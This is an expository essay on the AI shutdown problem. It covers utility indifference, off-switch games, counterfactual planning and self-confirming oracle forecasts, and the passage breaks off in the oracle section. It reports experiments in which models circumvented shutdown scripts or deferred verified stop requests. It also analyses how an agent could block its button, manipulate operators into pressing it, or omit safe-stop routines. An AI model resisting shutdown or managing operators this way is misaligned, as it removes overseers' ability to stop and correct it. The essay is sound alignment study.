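# Is deliberately miscalibrated planning an acceptable price for an AI agent that is neutral about shutdown?

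## The shutdown button and what it means to be neutral about it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, with some freedom to choose which ones. It may write and run code, send messages, spend money or steer a machine. The people who run it usually want to be able to stop it, since the goal they gave it may turn out to be wrong. Most software is easy to stop, but this becomes harder once an agent can work out that it has a shutdown button and can interfere with it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

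One family of proposals has the agent plan as if no one will ever press the shutdown button, or as if nothing it does affects whether someone will. An agent that plans this way has no reason to tamper with the button, but it uses probabilities that its designers know are wrong. Researchers disagree about whether neutrality about shutdown justifies this.

### Why an agent would guard its off switch

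Much of the theory concerns agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its estimated probability given that action, then adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total, whether or not that action keeps it running.

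Suppose such an agent is working on a job that its operators may stop early. It can leave the button alone and keep working (Leave), put a little effort into disabling the button (Block), or put more effort into arranging the work so that stopping halfway does little damage (Prepare).

| Option | Value with no press | Value after a press | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
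| Leave | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Block | 95 | −5 | 0.01 | 94 |
| Prepare | 90 | 60 | 0.3 | 81 |

The sum is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 for Leave, 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × (−5) = 94 for Block, and 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 for Prepare, so the agent picks Block. Blocking takes off 5 points whatever happens, but it cuts the risk to a job worth 100 points by 29 percentage points, so its sum is 24 points higher than Leave's.

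Nobody wants an agent that picks Block, because operators need to be able to stop a faulty agent. The table leaves out the value of that ability, since it uses the agent's own utility function to score the job. If the operators press the button because the job is going wrong, a failed press does them harm that the table doesn't count. Block scores 13 points more than Prepare and prevents a press in 29 cases out of 100, so the operators do better with Prepare if a prevented press loses them more than about 45 points on average. They cannot safely rely on writing this harm into the utility function, because they need the button most when the utility function is mistaken. Of the two options that leave the button working, Prepare scores 11 points higher, and an agent that respected the switch and used the right probabilities would choose it.

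The incentive does not depend on these particular numbers. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed an agent that acts once, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. They gave it a normal utility function, U_N, which scores how well it does its ordinary task, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which scores how well it shuts down once told to. The obvious way to combine them is to apply U_N if no press comes and U_S if one does. Let *v* be the value of carrying on, *c* the score for shutting down after a press, and *p* the chance of a press if the agent behaves normally. A manipulative action, such as deceiving the programmers, costs χ and lowers the chance of a press by δ. It comes out ahead whenever

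δ(*v* − χ − *c*) > (1 − *p*)χ.

The left side is the extra chance of carrying on, multiplied by how much better that is than shutting down. The right side is what the agent loses by manipulating in cases where no press was coming anyway. If *c* is low enough, the agent manipulates. If *c* is high enough, the agent will accept a loss to bring the press about, which may be worse. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that the programmers press it. Some value of *c* in between removes both incentives, but *v* changes over time. For example, if an agent that starts out balanced wins a lottery, it then has more to lose from a press. Utility indifference is a technique meant to keep the balance as *v* changes, by adding a compensating term so that the agent expects the same utility with or without a press.

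Thornley reached similar conclusions under weaker assumptions, without requiring the agent to have a utility function. His agent can leave the button alone, in which case the chance of a press is *g*, or try to lower that chance to *f* or raise it to *h*. If its preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press when it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press when it prefers the outcome with one. Two further theorems suggest why this is hard to avoid in a useful agent. Agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to do good work will often prefer one of the two outcomes, and the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

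### Resistance in current models

Today's language-model agents are not explicit expected-utility maximisers, yet some of them obstruct shutdown in tests. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad reviews the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. On Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt ranked shutdown above every other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading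 models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence for catastrophic risk, since it covers one harmless task and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The results fit an agent that protects its ability to finish its current task, and mostly stops doing so when the instructions clearly put shutdown first.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer measurements of how seven current models respond to a request to stop. The researchers took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut each one at some point, inserted the request, and observed what each model did next. The models could check a signature to find out whether the request came from the authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks,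 and 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded from working developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent of cases in all three settings, while the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks. When the researchers removed the signature check, the failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5 and to 47.5 per cent for Qwen.

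Some of that extra resistance may be reasonable caution about an unsigned message. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely resisted genuine requests, also obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had planted in files. But doubt about the sender does not explain all of the resistance, because 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the check had confirmed the signature. In one benchmark trial, the model Kimi K3 verified the request and deferred anyway because it had not yet submitted its finished work. The test also starts only when the request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that talked its operator out of ever asking would get a perfect score, so low rates of resistance are evidence that a model obeys requests but little evidence of whether it would try to prevent shutdown beforehand.

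### Five requirements, and neutrality

Soares and colleagues set out what a utility function would have to do to solve the problem. It should:

1. give the agent reason to shut down once someone presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent the press;
3. give it no reason to press the button itself, or to bring a press about in some other way;
4. lead it to build subordinate and successor agents only in so far as these obey shutdown commands too;
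5. otherwise leave it maximising U_N.

They knew of no utility function that met all five requirements. They used the button as a simple model of corrigibility, their term for an agent's readiness to tolerate or assist correction by its makers, and didn't expect anyone to put a literal button on a powerful machine. They also noticed a tension between the fourth requirement and the fifth, since keeping every new subsystem corrigible takes time and effort that a plain maximiser of U_N would spend on its task.

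Shutdown neutrality covers the second and third requirements. An agent is neutral in this sense if it does not give up any part of its job to make its shutdown more likely, less likely, earlier or later. Its actions may still affect the chance that someone presses the button, as almost anything an agent does may. For example, a neutral agent may work noisily if that is the best way to do the job, even though the noise may annoy the operators into stopping it.

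Neutrality is therefore a weak requirement. A neutral agent might still ignore the button after a press, or build a successor that has no button. In the table above, Block violates neutrality, but Leave and Prepare are compatible with it because neither changes the chance of a press. An agent can be neutral because it is exactly indifferent between continuing to run and stopping, or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains when one option gets slightly better.

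Thorstad drops one part of this target, the requirement that an agent never encourage its own shutdown, because encouragement might be welcome from an agent whose actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The objection has some force, but it assumes the agent can recognise that its actions are catastrophic, and the button exists partly for agents that cannot.

### Deference that needs no false belief

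One might try to get the right behaviour from an agent with true beliefs before accepting one that plans on a falsehood. The best-known attempt is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In it, a robot considers an action without knowing its value to a human. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human.

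Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once then has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits for a human who knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which raises the expected value to 6. The robot gains 4 by letting her control its off switch, because her decision carries information about what she wants. In general, the gain is the smaller of the expected benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off (here 6) and the expected harm it would do by acting regardless (here 4).

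A robot like this has accurate beliefs and is not neutral, since it would sacrifice up to 4 points to keep the switch working. But the gain from deferring shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes surer of what the human wants, and a robot that is certain will defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. If presses look random to the robot, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options.

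Thorstad uses the same mechanism against Thornley's theorems. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so an agent that cares about human wishes could want to keep running before the request and to stop after it, much as a dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the approach by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that a person communicates to it. Each act is paired with an instruction to shut down or not, and the person's preferences about the acts and about shutdown must be independent of each other.

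The weak point is the agent's model of what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used a small game to show what happens when that model contains an error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. The agent chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance and only the human knows which. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error and the agent calculates 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54. Both figures exceed 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky route whatever the human recommends. This loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, when the most anyone can win in a game is 2.

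Putting a shutdown button partway along the risky route does not help. The faulty agent treats an order to stop as information about θ, and no value of θ makes it prefer stopping. If the programmers hard-code obedience, so that an order to stop overrides the agent's calculation, the human can secure an average of 0.9. But when Carey adds a path around the place where the button works, the faulty agent takes that path and the losses return.

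The off-switch theorems hold when the agent's prior and reward model are right, but Carey shows that their guarantee can fail in just the kind of accident for which people want a button. He argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module works as its makers have verified. Hard-coding obedience is a step in that direction, but his last example shows that the agent must also have no reason to avoid the button. Planning on a falsehood is tempting because it could remove that reason even if the agent has misunderstood human values.

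### Three things people call a false belief

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events occur. If an agent gives a 30 per cent chance of a press on a hundred occasions like the one in the table, and the operators press on about thirty of them, it is calibrated about the button. Miscalibrated planning means choosing actions with probabilities known to differ from the agent's best estimates. This covers both an agent that uses no accurate estimate anywhere and one that has an accurate estimate but plans with something else. Much of the disagreement about these designs comes from treating different cases as the same kind of false belief.

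In the simplest case, the agent falsely assigns zero probability to the button being pressed, whether it is planning, answering questions, or interpreting what it sees. It would therefore mislead anyone who asked it about the button. It also wouldn't know what to believe after a press, because the usual rule for updating beliefs is undefined when the evidence had a probability of zero.

An agent can instead keep its beliefs accurate and choose its actions using a separate, edited model, as Holtman (2021) proposes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. A machine-learning system builds a model of the real world from data, and from it the designer constructs a planning world that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent works out which action would do best in the planning world, then performs that action in the real one. Holtman's example is a game in which a player throws a green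 die and a red die and adds the numbers. One can edit the model of the game so that the red die has a six on every side, and calculate the scores in this second game exactly, without making the model of the first game less accurate.

A designer can also change only the agent's objective, leaving its beliefs and world model alone. Soares and colleagues prove that, before it sees whether the button has been pressed, an agent with the utility-indifference objective they studied chooses exactly as a maximiser of U_N would if it believed that no press would come. The agent itself may accurately estimate the chance of a press at 0.3, but the compensation built into its objective makes that estimate irrelevant to its choice. "No press will come" is only an as-if belief, the belief that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would need in order to make the same choices.

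These agents could behave identically when faced with the shutdown button and still differ in what they can report and learn. Unlike the first, the last two have the correct probability available, so a designer could in principle let them use it for other purposes.

### Whether the price is acceptable

Holtman is the clearest defender of planning on a deliberate falsehood. He treats the gap between the planning world and the real world as the safety mechanism itself. He distinguishes using a mathematical model as a theory from using it as a specification. If someone throws two ones and records a score of twelve, that refutes a model meant as a theory of the dice game. If the model instead specifies how the game should go, the player has made a mistake. Holtman uses his models to specify agents, so on this view a planning world in which the button does nothing is no more a false belief than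 a rule of chess is. He also distinguishes the risk that an agent mispredicts the results of its actions from the risk that its goals are wrong, and his designs mainly address the second.

Soares and colleagues criticise Stuart Armstrong's original version of utility indifference for leading agents to act as if they had incorrect beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. Their objection is to how the agent acts, so it applies even if the agent has accurate beliefs somewhere. A related worry is that an agent that plans as if the button won't be pressed will count the 10 points it loses by choosing Prepare but none of the 60 that Prepare saves. Soares and colleagues also object that, under the version they analysed, an agent rewriting its own code would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

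Holtman's distinction seems to answer the objection about self-deception but not the one about gambles and preparation, because the agent acts in the real world, where the operators press the button three times in ten regardless of the planning model. How much harm this does depends on which fact the designer falsifies. An agent that assumes no press will come has no reason to prepare a safe stopping point, but one that assumes only that it cannot influence the press may still have every reason to prepare one.

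## The agent whose utilities are adjusted so that shutdown makes no difference

Utility indifference adds utility to outcomes that follow a press of the shutdown button, until they are worth as much to the agent, on average, as outcomes without a press. It doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

### Armstrong's explosives

The idea began with a thought experiment in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Nobody fully understands an AI's motives, so someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow it up at the first hint that it has turned against people. A very capable AI would get round this by first taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, it would probably leave them alone even when it turned on people, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. The detonator would therefore still work, although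 the AI would be no friendlier to people.

The simplest way to get this result would be to make the AI value destruction exactly as much as successful defection. Armstrong points out that anyone able to calculate the value of defection would just set that value to zero. He wanted a method for people who can edit the utility function but can't understand it.

Let *u* be the AI's utility function, and let X be an event with two possible results. If X = 1 the explosives almost certainly go off, and if X = 0 they don't. Sort the possible worlds in which X takes place into groups, so that all the worlds in a group share the same history up to X. Within a group, let U(E₁) be the probability-weighted average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U(E₀) the average where X = 0. The new utility function *v* is the same as *u* except in the worlds where X = 1. There it is

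*v* = *u* − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Suppose that in one group, the worlds with an explosion have an average utility of 10 and the worlds without one have an average of 80. The adjustment adds 70 to each explosion world's utility, which raises their average to 80. The AI still ranks the explosion worlds in the same order, because each gained the same amount. But it no longer gains anything by making an explosion more or less likely, because its expected utility stays the same.

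Grouping by history keeps the balance when the AI's prospects change, because the correction always matches the AI's current situation. Armstrong also proves that coarse and fine groupings agree. An AI that cannot yet tell two histories apart can use one average for both and refine it later. People with a cruder version of the utility function can still check that the two averages match.

He recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, with a constant probability and a result the AI cannot predict. If the AI discovered that X = 0 was impossible, the formula would require the average utility of worlds that cannot happen, which means dividing zero by zero. A shutdown button is different because people press it in response to what they see, and the agent can influence what they see.

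### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a button, using their agent that acts once, observes the button and acts again. If its first action is a₁, its score is U_N without a press and U_S + f(a₁) after one, where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] means the probability-weighted average of U_N over the cases in which the agent takes a₁ and no press follows. This part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The other part subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

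Because f depends only on the first action, it is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second. Adding a constant to every option does not change which option is best, so after a press the agent does whatever U_S rates highest, which is to shut down. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on a utility function that contains f.

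To see what it does before that, let *p* be the chance of a press after a₁. The agent's expected utility is

(1 − *p*) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + *p* × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)).

Substituting the definition of f turns the last bracket into E[U_N | no press; a₁]. The two terms now contain the same quantity, with weights that add up to 1, so the whole sum is just

E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The chance of a press no longer appears in the calculation, which gives Soares and colleagues their Theorem 4: the agent takes whichever of two first actions has the higher expected U_N given no press, regardless of how they affect the chance of a press. Theorem 5 restates this in terms of belief: until it observes the button, the agent chooses as if no press will come.

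In the running example, take the value after a press as the shutdown score.

| Option | Score with no press | Shutdown score after a press | Compensation f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Block | 95 | −5 | 100 | 95 |
| Prepare | 90 | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Each option now has the same score with or without a press, so the agent compares 100, 95 and 90 and picks Leave. The adjustment was meant to keep it from picking Block, and it does. Blocking would lower the agent's score by 5 points with no benefit, because a press no longer lowers the score.

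Soares and colleagues remark that the compensation need not be exact if interfering with the button loses the agent a lot of utility. Suppose a miscalculation leaves every total after a press *e* points too low. Leave is then worth 100 − 0.3*e* and Block 95 − 0.01*e*, so the agent still picks Leave unless the error exceeds about 17 points. If blocking lowered utility by only half a point, an error of 2 points would make the agent block. An agent that can disable its button with almost no loss of utility therefore needs very accurate compensation.

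Theorem 4 also does not cover ties. If blocking had no drawback, the agent would have no preference between Leave and Block, and if blocking sped up the job slightly, the agent would block. Both are compatible with shutdown neutrality, which only rules out accepting a loss to influence the button. But operators who rely on utility indifference have to make sure that tampering always leaves the agent worse off.

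### Why adjusted utilities and false beliefs lead to the same choices

An expected utility is a sum of products, each a probability multiplied by a utility. If one factor doubles and the other halves, the product stays the same and so do the agent's choices. If someone declines flood insurance, we can't tell from that choice whether she is sure no flood is coming, or expects one and feels that money would be no use to her once her home was gone.

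Decision theorists know this as the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, they fit an expected-utility calculation with a single set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. Without that assumption, infinitely many pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the same choices, as Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors stressed from 1990 onwards. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, adds that choices do not even reveal which events a person considers possible, because an event with zero probability has the same effect on behaviour as an event in which every option is worth the same.

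The same holds for artificial agents. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare two agents that can bet on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. The other is unsure how the coin will land but gets a fixed reward whenever it lands heads, whatever it has staked. It too will bet on tails at any odds, because a losing bet costs it nothing. They call this effective disbelief. Let Z be the disbelieved event, R the ordinary reward and *c* the fixed reward. The expected reward is then

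P(Z) × *c* + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z].

If the agent cannot change the probability of Z, only E[R | not Z] depends on what it does. It therefore makes the same choices as an agent that considers Z impossible.

The condition matters because an agent usually can change the probability of a press. If the designer fixed the example agent's score after a press at 50, Leave would be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 and Block 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 50 = 94.55, so the agent would block. It would also block at any other fixed score below about 83. A fixed score of 100 would stop that, but an agent that had chosen Prepare would then gain 10 points from a press, since its uninterrupted job is worth only 90. No single score works for every action, so the compensation has to equal the uninterrupted value of whichever action the agent has taken. This is why f is a function of a₁.

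Baccelli studies this kind of dependence on the act in general. A manager's effort changes the chances of a good year and is also a burden to her, so both the probabilities and the utilities vary with what she does. He shows that the two variations can cancel out. Suppose an option pays 49, 25 or 1. Someone who gives these payments probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and values money at face value, finds the option exactly as good as a sure 25. So does someone who values money by its square root and gives probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. Utility indifference uses this cancellation deliberately. The chance of a press varies with the act, and f varies to match, so that the agent chooses as if that chance were always zero.

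### The price in preparation, successors and bets

The agent refuses Prepare as well as Block, and refusing Prepare lowers true expected value by 11 points. The table of compensations shows why. Preparing saves 60 points if someone presses the button, and the agent's score counts that saving, but preparing also cuts the compensation from 100 points to 30. Of that 70-point drop, 60 points cancel the saving and the other 10 are the points lost because preparing slows the job. Preparing therefore leaves the agent 10 points worse off whether or not anyone presses the button.

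Theorem 6 generalises this. Suppose one action is better than another by ε according to U_N if the button is not pressed, and worse by δ according to U_S if it is. The agent prefers the first action, however small ε and however large δ. Leave and Prepare are a fairly mild instance, with ε = 10 and δ = 60.

Soares and colleagues give a more worrying instance. An agent starts a construction project and writes the software that will run the heavy machinery. The agent could include a routine that safely stops the machines when someone presses the shutdown button. If writing the routine would delay the project by even a minute, the agent leaves it out, although U_S may heavily penalise machines that keep running after a press. Pressing the button then stops the agent but not the machines, so the agent has made the button much less useful despite being neutral about it throughout.

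The fault is hard to remove because it follows from the requirement that the agent otherwise maximise U_N. An agent that simply maximised U_N and expected that the button would not be pressed would also leave out the routine. Soares and colleagues report that another version of the technique, unpublished at the time, avoids this failure but not the bad gambles.

Carey found a related weakness in a cruder scheme, where the reward for shutting down equals whatever the agent expects to receive once it has reached the place where the button works. This compensates the agent for the button being pressed, but not for going where it can be pressed. In his game, the agent let people shut it down only because the route around the button carried a slightly larger penalty. If we interpret that detour as the agent turning itself into a machine without a button, the scheme also fails to preserve shutdown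 in subagents. He suggests setting the reward to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown. Whether an agent would keep any such adjustment while rewriting itself is a further question.

Besides neglecting to use resources on its own shutdown, the agent will take on new risks. For example, it would accept a bet that gains 1 point if no press comes and loses 1,000 points if one does. With a 30 per cent chance of a press, the bet's expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −299.3 points, but the agent considers only the cases without a press and so values the bet at 1. If a press comes, the compensation cancels the loss in the agent's own score, but the operators still bear the loss.

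This can happen without a literal wager. A supplier might offer a small discount in return for a large cancellation charge, or a faster way of moving a database might leave the data unreadable if the process stops halfway. The agent accepts any such trade-off that benefits it if the shutdown button isn't pressed. A trading partner who knew how the agent worked could deliberately exploit it.

According to *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak condition of indifference to the button and a condition of sane betting between actions that make shutdown equally likely. The bet above shows how the two conflict. If the chance of a press is zero, the bet gains a point for certain, so the agent prefers to hold it. Suppose that, with or without the bet, the agent is also indifferent between a zero and a 30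 per cent chance of a press. Then it must still prefer to hold the bet when the chance is 30 per cent, even though it would lose almost 300 points on average.

This chain of comparisons applies to any agent with a utility function, so the agent has to give something up. It can refuse the bet if it is allowed to care about the button while holding a bet, but then even its sensible commitments give it a stake in not being stopped. For example, a calibrated agent would take a bet that pays 1 without a press and loses 2 with one, because that bet is worth 0.1 at the true odds. Once it holds the bet, a press would leave it 3 points worse off than no press. Every contract that a shutdown would disrupt has the same effect. Changing the formula for f therefore can't remove the willingness to take bad bets without letting the agent's commitments give it reasons to influence the button.

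### Managing the news

In all these cases the agent does not change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed. But it maximises E[U_N | no press; a₁], which is an average over the cases where the button is not pressed, and it can raise that average by changing which cases those are. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

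Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Heads is therefore certain given no press, and building the arm is worth 10. The agent builds it, and would do so even if building it lost it 4 points. The arm doesn't influence the coin, which still lands tails half the time, and whenever it does, the arm shuts the agent down.

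Soares and colleagues describe acting so that bad outcomes coincide with a press as "managing the news", a phrase they take from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis used it against evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Because an agent with utility indifference manages the news, it is not strictly neutral about shutdown. It will not accept a loss just to change the overall chance of a press, but it will accept one to have the press come in some circumstances and not in others. In this example, that raises the chance of its shutdown to a half.

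The less likely the agent is to succeed, the stronger this incentive becomes. An agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed unless the ticket wins will value the ticket as though it had already won. The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. If an outcome that scores very high on U_N would alarm the programmers and lead them to press the button, the agent has a reason to stop them from reacting that way. Soares and colleagues point out that this could mean tampering with the programmers themselves. Since U_N may be wrong, such an outcome could be exactly when people most need the button.

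An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button can get it pressed only by influencing the people who can. Suppose the agent's job is worth 100 points if all goes well and 40 after a setback, that a setback has a 20 per cent chance, and that the user presses the button 30 per cent of the time whether or not there is a setback. The agent expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Now suppose it can arrange to do something so frightening after any setback that the user is certain to press. Given no press, a setback is now impossible, so the plan is worth 100, and the agent would give up as much as 12 points of the job's value to arrange it. Setbacks would be as common as before, but the chance of a press would rise from 30 to 44 per cent. Even if a frightened user pressed only nine times in ten, the plan would still be worth about 98.

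The agent has to arrange this before it learns of a setback. Once it knows a setback has happened, all the remaining cases in which the button isn't pressed include the setback, so frightening the user no longer improves the average across those cases. The danger therefore comes mainly from agents that can commit themselves in advance, for instance by leaving a script to run when some measurement falls below a threshold. An agent that writes its own software can do this quite easily.

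Conditioning on no press also distorts the agent's ordinary judgement, even when it isn't manipulating anything. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent's work contains a serious fault. Operators press the button 90 per cent of the time when there is a fault and 15 per cent of the time when there isn't, or 30 per cent of the time overall. Only about 3 per cent of the runs without a press contain a fault, because the operators have stopped most of the faulty ones. A check that lowers utility by 5 points and prevents a loss of 40 is worth making at the true fault rate, where it saves 8 points on average. At 3 per cent it saves only about 1, so the agent skips it. The agent therefore does less to avoid faults when operators are better at catching them.

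### Stipulating that no press comes

Soares and colleagues thought that replacing conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. When the agent conditions on no press, it asks what the world is probably like, given that nobody pressed the button. When it reasons counterfactually, it instead takes the world as it is, sets the button to unpressed, and asks what would happen next. It therefore infers nothing about earlier events from the button being unpressed. If the coin has landed tails and the arm has swung towards the button, the agent considers a world in which the coin is still tails and the button somehow stays unpressed.

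With this change, the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, minus the utility lost in building it, so the agent doesn't build it. A plan to frighten the user is worth 88, minus the utility lost in carrying it out, and the agent rejects that too. In the example with the faults, the agent estimates the chance of faults at 20 per cent and makes the check.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give several ways to construct rewards like this, and illustrate them with a robot at a concert. At the entrance, the robot decides who gets a wristband marking them as old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar and earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses a point each time it asks for identification. Humans also check one person in a hundred, and the robot loses a point for each wristband decision they find it got wrong. Half the visitors are adults, and looks are a reliable guide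 two times in three. The robot would earn about 0.5 points per visitor by giving wristbands only to people who look adult, but 0.99 by giving them to everybody, so it does that and serves minors.

Their remedy closest to the shutdown case is a corrective reward, which the robot receives when it moves from the door to the bar. It equals what the robot could still have earned under its old reward, minus what it now expects to earn under its new one, both calculated from the situation at that moment. Handing out extra wristbands raises the expected earnings at the bar but lowers the correction by the same amount. The robot therefore judges people by their appearance at the door, and later serves whoever has a wristband. They prove that an agent with this correction acts optimally for its old reward before the change and for its new reward afterwards.

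Applied to a button, the correction would compensate the agent for what it could still have achieved from its actual situation when the button was pressed. After a coin has landed tails, that is nothing. The compensation in the version with the arm was larger because it depended only on the agent's first action, not on how the coin had landed. Armstrong's separate correction for each history already had the advantage of reflecting the agent's actual situation, as long as the bad news came before the event and did not determine its outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that an agent could delete the corrective reward without expecting to lose anything, which bears on whether the adjustment would last.

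Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider tying the reward to what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. The concert robot could sell drinks to people who would have had a wristband if it had always asked for identification. Being generous at the door would not change who those people are. The method works for the concert but not for a shutdown button, because the agent would respond to whether people would have pressed the button if it had followed the default policy, not to whether they actually pressed it. They say that the method is no use to people who want real control over the agent.

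The effect of the two kinds of reasoning on the examples so far is as follows, leaving out the cost of building the arm.

| Choice | True expected value | Value given no press | Value with no press stipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Block | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Prepare | 81 | 90 | 90 |
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Accept the bet | −299.3 | 1 | 1 |

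Only the arm has changed. The agent still picks Leave over Prepare, still accepts the bet, and still leaves the shutdown routine out of its machinery. It managed the news because it treated an unpressed button as evidence about the coin, and the stipulation removes that evidence. It fails to prepare for a different reason. Preparation helps only after a press, and an agent that plans for a world without a press gives that benefit no weight, whatever leads it to plan for that world. It would have to give some weight to the pressed state too in order to value Prepare.

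Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to implement the stipulation with real events that the agent cannot influence. For a button, this could be a random device that occasionally jams it, so that presses don't register. The agent's normal score would count only when the button is jammed, and its shutdown score would count when a second rare event forces a press. This creates another difficulty, because the agent cannot tell in advance when the device will jam the button and so always behaves as if it will.

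The AI Alignment Forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* objects that such an agent ignores nearly all of the real probability and acts on strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. An agent that conditions on the button not being pressed plans for operators who are mostly content to let it run. If the absence of a press is stipulated instead, the agent plans for operators who may want to stop it, push the button and find that nothing happens. They might then try something more drastic, such as a bomb. The post calls it brittle and unrealistic to rely on telling people never to do this. As long as the agent expects them to try, it has a reason to protect itself against every means of stopping it other than the button.

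## The oracle that answers as if nobody will read its answer

An agent that plans as if its shutdown button were jammed does nearly all of its work when the button isn't jammed, so its assumption is usually false. Designers have an easier task with an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, because they can hide some of its answers and score it only on those. The oracle answers as if nobody will read its answers, and this assumption is true for every answer that affects its score.

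### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that scoring an oracle on accuracy rewards it for answers that make events easier to predict. One such answer is a self-confirming prediction, which comes true because people read it.

Suppose health officials ask an oracle how many people will catch an infection next month. If nobody reads the forecast, there will be 1,200 cases. If the officials publish a forecast of *y*, people take precautions in proportion to it, and there will be 1,200 − 0.5*y* cases. An oracle scored on its published forecasts does best when the forecast equals the outcome, which happens when *y* = 1,200 − 0.5*y*, or *y* = 800.

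An oracle can reach this number without understanding anything about its readers. If it forecasts 1,200 in the first month and the previous month's outcome in every month after that, its forecasts are 1,200, 600, 900, 750, 825 and so on, approaching 800.

The forecast of 800 cases is accurate, and no other published forecast would be. But publishing a forecast of 1,200 would have led people to take more precautions and cut the number of cases to 600, so the accurate forecast leaves 200 more people ill.

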